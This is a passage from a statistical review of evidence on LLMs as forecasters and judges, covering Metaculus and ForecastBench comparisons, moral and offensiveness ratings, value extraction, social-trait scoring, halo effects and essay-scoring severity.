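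The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the amounts the 30 projects eventually raised, and several other models exceeded 0.60. The human forecasters' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Gemini put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are wide, at about 0.52 to 0.87 for Gemini and 0.11 to 0.70 for the best human. But chance alone is unlikely to explain why several models scored higher than every human.

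Combining models, or models with people, did not beat the best single model, although nobody could know in advance which model that would be.

The money raised on Kickstarter depends on the decisions of thousands of backers. The models may therefore have been good at predicting what appeals to people, which is part of judging demand. The study does not show that they can predict whether a product will work or a company will survive.

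### Professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same future outcomes, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The organisers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots, then compare a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals, usually using each team's median forecast.

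The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. It is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities. If the bots gave 70% and the professionals 80% to an event that happened, the bots would score about −13. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against professionals |
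|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest result, published in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December (Wilson, 2026), shows that the professionals' lead over the bots is now so small that chance could easily account for it (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but nine did in the spring.

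Teams with similar average scores can make different forecasts. On the 99 questions that both teams answered in the spring, the professionals did better on 64%, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots did relatively well on the 21 questions that asked for a number and worse on the nine multiple-choice questions, though these are small samples.

The strongest bots are also more elaborate than a judge with a single prompt. The spring winner searched the news in several ways, used several models and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus's own bots used one standard prompt and a news summary, and none finished in the top ten. Adding more bots did not make up for a lack of skill in the summer, when a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

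The Forecasting Research Institute runs a better-known comparison, ForecastBench, which measures models against superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy.

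This evidence is weaker than Metaculus's because the newest models and the superforecasters did not answer the same questions. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters, objects to comparing improving systems with an old human result. The institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

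Some ForecastBench questions also come with the current price on a prediction market, which is roughly the probability its traders assign to the event. A model can do well on these questions by copying the price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 forecasters scored worse than the price they were given and none reliably beat it. Copying the price would reproduce human judgement almost perfectly without adding any information.

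A model that is less accurate than the market can still improve the market's forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did worse than market prices on a set of harder questions, but combining the two forecasts did better than market prices alone. Suppose the market gives two events probabilities of 80% and 40%, the model gives them 40% and 70%, and both events happen. The market's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.20 and the model's is 0.225, but the average of their forecasts scores 0.18. The model helps because its mistakes differ from the market's, though those differences would lower its score on a test of agreement.

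Many other claims that models have overtaken superforecasters rely on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting these tests because the answer can leak into the material a model searches.

### Do judges know when they are unsure?

Language models rarely report low confidence when they score business ideas. In the data that Hirota and colleagues collected, the share of confidence ratings below 80 out of 100 was highest for the specificity of materials chemistry ideas, at 0.319%. It was 0.000% for innovativeness and market size in all three fields, even though the models' agreement with experts on market size was often close to zero.

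This looks like overconfidence, but a low alpha does not prove it. If an expert gives 85 of 100 ideas a 3, a judge that always answers 3 with a confidence of 85 is perfectly calibrated, even though its alpha is slightly below zero. Disagreement between experts is better evidence. When two experts give an idea different scores, a judge can match only one of them. If pairs of experts gave the same score to half the ideas, a judge that didn't know whose score to match could be right at most 75% of the time, so a confidence of 80 would always be too high.

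The prompt also doesn't define whether the judge should be confident that the score follows the rubric or that a particular expert would give the same score. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by asking for the probability that a given expert will choose that score, then grading the probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better. A judge that assigns 90% every time and matches the expert's score on 40 of 100 ideas would get 0.49. With the same ratings but a probability of 40% each time, it would get 0.24.

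*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that language models cannot monitor their own errors and produce "forced confidence" instead. The tournament results count against a strong version of this view, because bots could not have come so close to professionals if their probabilities were mostly unrelated to outcomes. But good probabilities may depend on the system around the model. *AIA Forecaster*, for instance, statistically corrects biases in its models' forecasts.

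### Sixteen managers and one judge

When a decision has no recorded outcome, researchers can test only whether a model agrees with people. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* used invented business scenarios. In one, a company must decide how to launch an AI companion that users become emotionally dependent on. A safety summit with unknown consequences is approaching. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended what to do in each scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the recommendations from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and 16 practising managers did the same for ten scenarios.

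| Criterion | Judge's rank correlation with the managers' mean | Judge's average score | Managers' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification quality | 0.915 | 3.30 | 4.45 |
| Constraint adherence | 0.898 | 3.20 | 4.66 |
| Agreement with the decision | 0.700 | 3.50 | 4.59 |
| Actionability | 0.530 | 4.10 | 4.61 |

Across all four criteria, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the managers' mean, while the average correlation between two managers was only 0.158. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the mean of 16 managers is less noisy than one manager's scores. By the pooling formula, another manager would have a correlation of about 0.34 with that mean, which is still below the judge's. However, the judge was much stricter than the managers, and only 57.5% of its scores were within a point of their mean.

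The managers' averages are all close to the maximum of 5, which makes the correlations hard to interpret. When nearly everyone gives a 4 or a 5, the recommendations' total scores differ by only a few points. Suppose three recommendations get 73, 74 and 75 points from 16 managers, for averages of 4.56, 4.63 and 4.69, and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, so the rank correlation is 1. If two managers score the first recommendation a point higher and two others score the third a point lower, the managers' order reverses and the correlation becomes −1. Only four of the 48 human scores have changed, and the managers still rate all three recommendations highly.

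The researchers attribute the low correlation for actionability to this effect. But the managers' average was even higher for constraint adherence, where the correlation was 0.898. The judge also gave high marks for actionability, which left it less room to separate the recommendations and may explain the difference. The difference may also be due to chance. With ten scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for actionability runs from about −0.15 to 0.87 and overlaps with those for the other three criteria.

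In the full experiment, the judge's scores for constraint adherence rose from 3.15 to 4.53 after experts cleared up every ambiguity in the problem, but its scores for actionability hardly changed. The researchers warn that a manager could mistake a detailed, practical plan for one based on solid facts. The risk is plausible, but their evidence for it comes from the judge's actionability scores, and actionability is the criterion on which it is least clear that managers would agree with the judge.

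## Can models reproduce judgements that rest on values?

When a judgement rests on values, such as whether an act is acceptable or a comment is offensive, no later outcome can show who was right. Researchers can only compare a model's judgements with people's, and people may disagree. If half the raters give a comment a 1 for offensiveness and the other half give it a 5, a model that always gives it a 3 matches their mean exactly, even though no rater gave it a 3.

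### Comparing distributions instead of averages

A fairer test compares how often the judge and the raters give each score. One simple measure of the distance between them is:

D = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|

Here p(s) is the share of raters who give the score s, q(s) is the share of the judge's answers that give it, and the sum covers every score on the scale. D is the share of the judge's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. For the judge that always gives a 3, D is ½ × (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1, the largest possible distance. A judge that always gives a 5 has a D of 0.5, because it agrees with half the raters. A judge that splits its answers equally between 1 and 5 has a D of 0.

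D ignores how far apart the scores are. An alternative is to measure how many points, on average, the judge's answers would have to move to match the raters' scores. Always giving a 3 and always giving a 5 are then both 2 points from the raters, so a judge that matches the mean still scores no better. For yes-or-no judgements, both measures equal the difference in the share of yes answers. If 70% of people call an act acceptable and 90% of the judge's answers do, the distance is 0.2.

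Researchers can use a model to estimate how people's judgements are split by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, or by asking it directly what share of people would say yes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in 120 otherwise identical set-ups, covering hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking directly came closer to the human split in 92.5% of them. Repeated answers may mostly reflect how consistently the model gives the same verdict, which may have little to do with how divided people are.

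Ni and colleagues also measure a separate skill, whether a judge predicts more disagreement on items that divide people more. If 20% of raters call a post hateful and the judge predicts 80%, it predicts the right amount of disagreement but the wrong majority, and D is 0.6.

### Moral acceptability

The best-known early result comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios and people's average ratings. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. Where the data could be broken down by gender and age, the correlation was above 0.93 for every group. Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote" and warned that models capture average judgements better than variation. They also found exceptions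 where intuitions compete. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, repeated the test with 30 of the scenarios, 374 Americans and four models. Ratings ran from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The models' ratings again correlated very highly with people's average ratings, at 0.97 to 0.99. But the scenarios were easy to tell apart, because people's averages were all either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A judge that gave every good act one score and every bad act another would have had a correlation of about 0.99.

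The researchers then changed a few words in each scenario, sometimes only one letter, so that the meaning changed:

| Original act | Changed to | People's average, before and after | GPT-4o-mini's average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.94, 0.48 | −3.90, −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | to kill rats | −2.78, 1.24 | −3.96, −1.59 |
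| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60, −1.35 | 3.86, 3.81 |

People's average ratings moved by a mean of 2.2 points, and the models' by only 0.4 to 1.3. The correlations between models and people fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Part of that fall comes from the new scenarios, because people's average ratings for 28 of the 30 were between −2 and 2, and a narrower range lowers any correlation. The narrower range doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's rating for the shaved elder, though. The models were small or old even in 2025, so the result is better evidence that the original correlation of 0.95 shouldn't be trusted than it is evidence of what current models can do.

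Human judgements of real dilemmas are harder to reproduce. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had a model rewrite each post and kept only those the model no longer recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human verdicts each. Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had, and the researchers measured the difference between the models' and people's shares of "acceptable" verdicts.

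GPT models did best, with an average difference of 0.25, and a panel that mixed several models reached 0.22. This is little or no better than predicting a 50–50 split every time without reading the text, which would have been off by about 0.25 because the dilemmas were spread almost evenly between an even split and full consensus.

The models matched people well when at least 90% of commenters agreed. Near an even split, the difference between models and people rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the mixed panel. With 32 verdicts on each side, chance alone would have produced a difference of about 0.10 even if the models had answered in the same proportions as people. The models' main failing was often giving the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". Any judge that does this will match people well where they agree and poorly where they don't, even if it always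 picks the majority's side. Assigning the models an age and gender for each answer didn't help.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also reports that models can appear to agree with people on clear cases of kidney allocation but diverge sharply on contested ones. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that models match human preferences when there is little ambiguity, but become uncertain or exaggerate human biases in complex cases.

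Models can also reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026), models often agreed with the human majority on 500 moral questions but put different weight on harm, respect, promises, justice and what people deserve. Russo and colleagues found that the models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some narrowing is expected because a handful of models wrote as many explanations as a large number of people did.

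### Differences between countries and groups

A model's answers can be close to those of people in every country and still miss how countries differ. Suppose 80% of people in one country would save a younger person over an older one, and 60% in another would. A model that answers 70% for both is off by only 10 percentage points each time, but it misses the difference between the countries. The high correlations that Dillion and colleagues found for each gender and age group could hide the same problem, because a single set of answers can correlate highly with every group when the groups mostly agree.

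*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) tested whether models' moral trade-offs shift between countries as people's do. Over 864 comparisons between pairs of countries, Kendall's tau was 0.086, little better than chance. Mistral Large did best, at 0.315. Only prompts that combined examples with step-by-step reasoning consistently gave positive results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that models' moral judgements align well with people's when the prompt is in some languages and poorly when it is in others.

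Models predict a group's survey answers slightly better when given information about the group's values. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had three models predict the most common answer to survey questions among American demographic groups defined by traits such as religion, income and party. The models were right 51–57% of the time when given only the group, and 56–59% of the time when also given a profile of its values built from a small part of the survey.

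### Offensiveness and safety

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 1,400 replies that people had written to hateful messages. Experts had scored the replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness, and whether someone could post them without editing. Agreement between the models and the experts was low. The best result was Qwen 2.5 72B's on coherence, which measured whether a reply made specific, coherent arguments against the hateful message. Its scores had a weighted kappa of 0.19 and a rank correlation of 0.42 with the experts' scores.

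A score offset could explain much of the gap between those two figures, because the experts scored harshly. They gave 95% of the replies a 1 or 2 for coherence and none a 5.

Asking the models to choose the better of two replies didn't solve the problem. Qwen's kappa was 0.25 when it compared two replies to the same message, but 0.35 when the researchers worked out its choice from the scores it had given each reply separately. This goes against the earlier evidence that models are better at comparing than at scoring. One possible reason is that the experts' scores were tied for half of these pairs, and a model may be less likely to call a tie when it sees two replies side by side.

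The models agreed with each other far more than with the experts. When choosing the more coherent reply, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts. Using one of these models to check the other would have greatly overstated how well it matched expert judgement.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that models judging the safety of chatbot answers were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with one another, especially about cultural sensitivity. Because the study compared only models, it can't show which of them is closest to people, or to which people. The earlier test with 13 demographic groups is more informative here, since most of the judges that passed against the full pool failed with at least one group.

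Training models to reason may make them worse at predicting where people will disagree. Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train on problems that have a single checkable answer. On the items that divided raters most, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. However, asking ordinary models to think step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The training probably matters more, since it rewards a model for settling on one answer.

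### The values people express

A judge can recognise that a text celebrates achievement without taking a position on how much achievement matters. Identifying the values a text expresses should be easier than sharing people's values, because at least some of the evidence is in the text.

Kim and colleagues scored how strongly texts support or oppose a given value, from −10 to 10. When they asked several models for a score directly, the models disagreed in 48% of cases on whether a text supported or opposed the value. They therefore had models choose which of two texts supports the value more, repeated this many times, and found the scores that best explained the choices. In this method, a text with score a is chosen over a text with score b with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), so a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being chosen. They then converted these scores to the scale from −10 to 10.

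Twenty-five people provided 2,000 ratings. The new method's scores, which are based on choices, differed from these ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings from four individual models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points. People and the new method picked the same text in 85.3% of pairs. They disagreed mostly on pairs that the method scored similarly, with an average gap of 2.8 points between the two texts, compared with 6.4 where they agreed.

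This comparison favours the new method, because its scores pool many choices by several models while each direct rating came from one model. Averaging the direct ratings might have closed part of the gap. People had also corrected some of the method's scores after models flagged them as implausible. It is hard to tell whether 1.4 points is at the human level without knowing how far apart two people's ratings would be.

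*Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews in which people rarely state their values outright. Six experts in ethnographic analysis read the transcripts of 12 interviews in China, each about two hours long, on people's hopes, worries and family lives. For each interview, they identified the three most prominent of ten broad values, such as security and achievement. They often disagreed (alpha = 0.389). Four open-weight models did the same task with eight combinations of prompt and transcript format.

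The best model, Qwen3, matched the experts' majority choice about as well as an individual expert matched the others, with an F1 of 0.57 compared with 0.58. In both cases, fewer than two of the three values matched on average. Qwen3 was worse than the experts at ranking the three values, scoring 0.37 compared with their 0.52.

To compare average profiles, the researchers calculated how often the experts and each model chose each value in an interview, then measured the similarity between the two lists with a cosine, where 1 means the same proportions. Qwen3 reached 0.833, and two other models were close behind. But cosines tend to be high when no number in a list can be negative. For example, if the shares of experts who chose the ten values were 80%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 0% and 0%, a judge that chose every value equally often would still have a cosine of 0.76 with them.

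The models were less successful at matching the experts' uncertainty about each value. For each value, Kostina and colleagues measured how much the experts' choices varied and how much a model's choices varied when the prompt changed. The rank correlation between the two was 0.457 for Qwen3 and between 0.31 and 0.38 for the others. DeepSeek's choices varied by almost exactly the same amount overall as the experts' did, but it had the lowest correlation, so it was often uncertain about different values than the experts were.

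Rewording a prompt is a rough substitute for asking another expert, because a model might be able to identify which values are debatable and still give the same answer to every version of the question. Asking it to estimate how many experts would choose each value, as Ni and colleagues did with raters, would be a more direct test. The study also used only 12 interviews and four fairly small models, so it provides little evidence about the strongest current systems. All four models chose security much more often than the experts did. They may have detected something the experts missed, but a bias from training would produce the same result.

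### Deference, caution and other social traits

Judging whether someone is too cautious or too deferential also depends on social norms. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people rated 300 chatbot responses for five traits, with about three ratings per response. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same responses, except that none rated responses from its own developer's models. Contreras then combined their scores.

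| Trait | Reliability of the raters' average | Judges' agreement with raters on single responses (intraclass correlation) | Correlation after averaging scores for each chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (caution, refusing unclear requests) | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity (unrequested detail and disclaimers) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user) | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
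| Boldness (originality and confidence) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference (keeping to the request, withholding judgement) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

On single responses, the ordinary correlation between judges and raters ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Because the raters disagreed with each other, even a judge that perfectly predicted what they had in common would reach only about 0.66 on guardedness and 0.45 on deference. The judges came close to this limit on guardedness but fell well short of it on deference.

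Another person might not have matched the raters' average better than the judges did. By the pooling formula, an additional rater would have correlated with that average at only about 0.29 on guardedness and 0.12 on deference. But this comparison favours the judges, because Contreras picked responses that covered the full range of their scores, which raises their correlations, and because combining several models gives them an advantage over one person. The judges also agreed poorly with each other on deference, so the trait may be too loosely defined.

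Model judges and people can interpret a trait such as verbosity differently. Across chatbots, the judges' verbosity scores had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human scores. People seem to have considered some long answers suitably thorough.

Judges may also share a standard with the models they assess. The chatbots' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' scores but only 0.18 with people's. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.042) and was one of several that Contreras could have tested, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it is confirmed, adding more judges wouldn't correct the bias, because they would all have it.

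### Is disagreement noise or legitimate difference?

Some researchers treat disagreement as an obstacle to finding a group's shared view. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) shows that a single outlier can badly distort a simple mean of several models' moral judgements, and proposes a better way to combine their scores. Others want to preserve disagreement. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) points out that moral dilemmas involve competing legitimate values, and warns that pushing models towards one correct answer could suppress trade-offs that depend on relationships and culture.

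There is good evidence that some disagreement is noise. The business experts described earlier changed many of their own scores when they rated proposals again, which differences in values between people can't explain. In the social-trait study, averaging over many responses raised the correlation between judges and raters from 0.14 to 0.38 for deference and from 0.60 to 0.78 for guardedness, as we would expect if many differences on single responses are accidental. Models' answers are noisy too. In the interview study, a majority vote of three models scored about 0.10 higher on F1 than the average single model.

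But noise can't explain all of the disagreement. Ni and colleagues found signs that the disagreement in their datasets was partly predictable, which it would not be if carelessness were the only cause. They also cite several studies in which most disagreement had systematic causes, such as ambiguous wording or missing context. Averaging hides the effects of ambiguity as well as differences in values, which are a separate cause of disagreement. The experts and crowdworkers who scored the same news summaries are a clearer case. Each panel was consistent, but the two hardly agreed at all, so their combined mean would not have described either panel's judgements.

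Asking the same people twice would show how much of the variation in scores comes from inconsistent raters and how much from lasting disagreement between them. Suppose three raters score a comment 1 and later 2 for offensiveness, and three others score it 4 and later 5. Averaging each person's two scores removes the inconsistency and leaves three people at 1.5 and three at 4.5. Averaging all six people gives 3, which also removes the disagreement between the groups. The evidence therefore supports averaging repeated scores from one person, or scores from people who apply the same standard, but not averaging across groups that consistently differ. A model used as a judge could then predict the scores of each group, or even of one person.

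A distribution of ratings can show a moderator that half the raters would object strongly to a comment, which a single score of 3 would not show. The moderator still has to decide whether to remove the comment.

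## Do models apply each criterion separately?

A judge can agree with people about novelty without assessing novelty. Suppose a rater scores five ideas for clarity and novelty, and two judges score the same ideas for novelty. One judge bases these scores only on how clearly each idea is written. The other considers novelty but makes some mistakes.

| Idea | Rater's clarity score | Rater's novelty score | Clarity-reading judge's novelty score | Novelty-reading judge's novelty score |
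|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The judge that scores clarity has a correlation of 0.8 with the rater's novelty scores, compared with 0.7 for the judge that scores novelty, so a test of agreement on novelty would favour the wrong judge. The problem appears only when clarity and novelty rank ideas differently. Idea A is more novel but less clear than B, and D is more novel but less clear than E. The judge that scores clarity puts both pairs in the wrong order, while the judge that scores novelty gets both right.

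This is an extreme case of halo, in which a general impression or a single quality affects the scores on other criteria. But a strong correlation between criteria doesn't prove halo, because the qualities themselves can be correlated. The rater's own clarity and novelty scores correlate at 0.8 here, which may be accurate, since people who think hard about an idea often describe it well too.

### Scores that move together

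A model's scores for different criteria can be almost identical. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in one reply. GPT-4's scores for different criteria correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for people's scores. Moving coherence to a different place in the list changed its scores. Real similarities between the criteria can't explain that change. GPT-4's earlier scores were influencing its later ones.

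*Brittlebench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a judge that scored several qualities of models' reasoning. All the scores correlated at 0.9 or more, so the researchers used only the overall score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats this as a problem of discriminant validity, the principle that measures of different qualities should give different results.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. Four model judges compared chatbots' answers with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93. Some of this correlation may be real, since a stronger chatbot is likely to be both more correct and more complete.

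The researchers also tested how well the five scores predicted the overall verdict. The scores left 26% of the variation in the verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 71–90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, depending on the settings. This doesn't look like a simple halo effect, because a general impression that influenced all five scores should also influence the overall verdict. DeepSeek's verdicts seem to have depended on something outside the rubric, or on chance. All four judge models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

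### Twelve judges mark student essays

A fairer test of halo has to allow for the fact that good work is often good in several ways. Sunkavalli (2026) attempted such a test in *LLM Judges as Raters*, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five skills worth up to 200 points each. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays that two trained raters had marked. Each judge scored each of its essays three times.

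The audit first measured severity, the term in educational testing for a score offset. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human reference score, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below it. Yet all 12 judges correlated with the reference at between 0.47 and 0.56, so comparing correlations would not have revealed this 219-point gap.

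On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the eleven judges' averages spanned 15–33% of it. Eleven scorers will usually span a wider range than two, but the judges' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times the raters'.

Severity matters most when a score decides who passes. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all the essays passed under the reference scores but failed under those from Amazon's Nova Lite. A model update can also change severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

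To measure halo, Sunkavalli used a model from educational testing that predicts each score:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = q − s − d − tₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the judge gives score level k, q is the essay's overall quality, s is the judge's severity, d is the difficulty of the skill, and tₖ is the difficulty of reaching level k. The full model also has a term for the three rounds of scoring. Sunkavalli compared the actual scores with the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both, 40 points above each prediction. If such differences regularly rise and fall together, one impression may be influencing both scores. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average correlation between these differences over all pairs of skills.

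The judges' average was 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite. On the same measure, the trained raters' values were 0.00–0.07 for one set of English essays and 0.26 for another, averaging 0.148. The judges therefore appeared to show more halo than people, by just over the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance.

That comparison used different essays, languages and criteria for judges and people. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 judges score the two sets of English essays on the raters' own criteria, and fitted one model to everyone's scores on each set. The result reversed:

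| English essays | Judges' median halo | Judges' range | The two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone rater on either set. But the raters' halo figures were much higher than in the first comparison, even though the scores they had given were the same. This is probably because 11 judges and only two people now determined each essay's estimated quality. A rater who liked an essay more than the judges did would score above the prediction on every criterion, which looks like halo even if the rater considered each criterion separately. Sunkavalli had analysed the human reference for the Brazilian essays together with 12 judges, and its figure was also high, at 0.48.

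The reversed comparison may therefore be unfair to people, as the original may have been to judges. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that the extra check might never have happened if the first result had been the opposite.

### Edits that should change a verdict

Researchers can avoid some of these statistical difficulties by changing one quality of an item and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. Chen and colleagues did this with scientific claims, using the criterion of whether a claim goes further than its evidence. For example, a claim might say that a method may improve performance in one river basin. Changing "one river basin" to "all river basins" makes the claim broader, and changing "may improve" to "substantially improves" makes it stronger. If the evidence stays the same, either edit should change the verdict, but reformatting the sentence or reordering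 its clauses should not.

Three people labelled 478 edits, and the researchers kept only those for which a majority agreed with the intended effect. Seven judges then graded the claims. The researchers turned each judge's grades into verdicts, using a cut-off strict enough that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after the harmless edits.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
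|---|---|---|
| New format, tone or clause order | No | 5.5% |
| Claim covers more cases | Yes | 38.3% |
| Claim is stated more strongly | Yes | 26.2% |

Judges changed their verdicts for 31.9% of meaningful edits across both kinds. That is nearly six times the rate for harmless edits, so the judges were responding to the criterion, but they missed about two thirds of the meaningful edits. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9.3%. When an edit removed a hedge such as "may", judges detected it only 21.0% of the time.

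These figures depend partly on the strict cut-off. A looser one would catch more real changes, but more verdicts would also change after harmless edits. The people saw both versions of a claim together, which probably made the difference easier to notice. All seven judges were fairly cheap models, and stronger ones may do better. The test covers only one criterion, so it can show that a judge missed a change in that criterion but not whether another quality influenced the verdict.

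### Labels that don't need the criterion

A judge that misses such changes can still agree well with human labels. Chen and colleagues tested predictors on MT-Bench that use surface features such as length and punctuation. These predictors also beat random guessing (50%) on three other public datasets of answer pairs.

| Dataset | Labels matched by surface features |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
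| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

The paper says this 55–67% range covers five datasets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of individual answers and has no figure for pairs. Surface features predicted its ratings only slightly better than chance.

RewardBench shows how difficult it is to remove these clues. It was designed to prevent judges from succeeding by choosing the longer answer, and as a result choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench presents each pair in three styles, which probably explains why surface features helped least there.

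Human ratings can also mix criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that HelpSteer2's correctness ratings correlate at 0.94 with its overall helpfulness ratings. A judge could therefore match the correctness ratings closely by scoring helpfulness, without checking any facts. On LFQA, a dataset of answers to everyday questions, a predictor that used only the answer's source (ChatGPT or a Reddit user) matched 68.1% of the labels. The best of three language-model judges matched 71.6%, which was not significantly better.

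### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric?

An obvious remedy for halo is to ask the judge about each criterion in a separate request. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether this improves accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored items from nine human-labelled datasets, including chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays and chatbot replies. Each judge scored every item twice, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one request.

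With three judges and nine datasets, there were 27 comparisons. Accuracy was about the same in 16 of them (within five percentage points), and seven were inconclusive. The other four showed clear differences, but in both directions:

- On learners' essays, scoring the whole rubric at once raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1.
- On LFQA, it lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points.
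- On HelpSteer2, it lowered Gemini's accuracy by 4.5 points.

The gains on essays may have come from less severe scoring. Both judges scored the essays lower than the raters did, but the gap narrowed when they saw the whole rubric. Luna's average gap, for example, shrank from 1.28 levels to 1.05. Accuracy also did not improve on every criterion. Luna's rose from 13% to 31% on syntax but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion.

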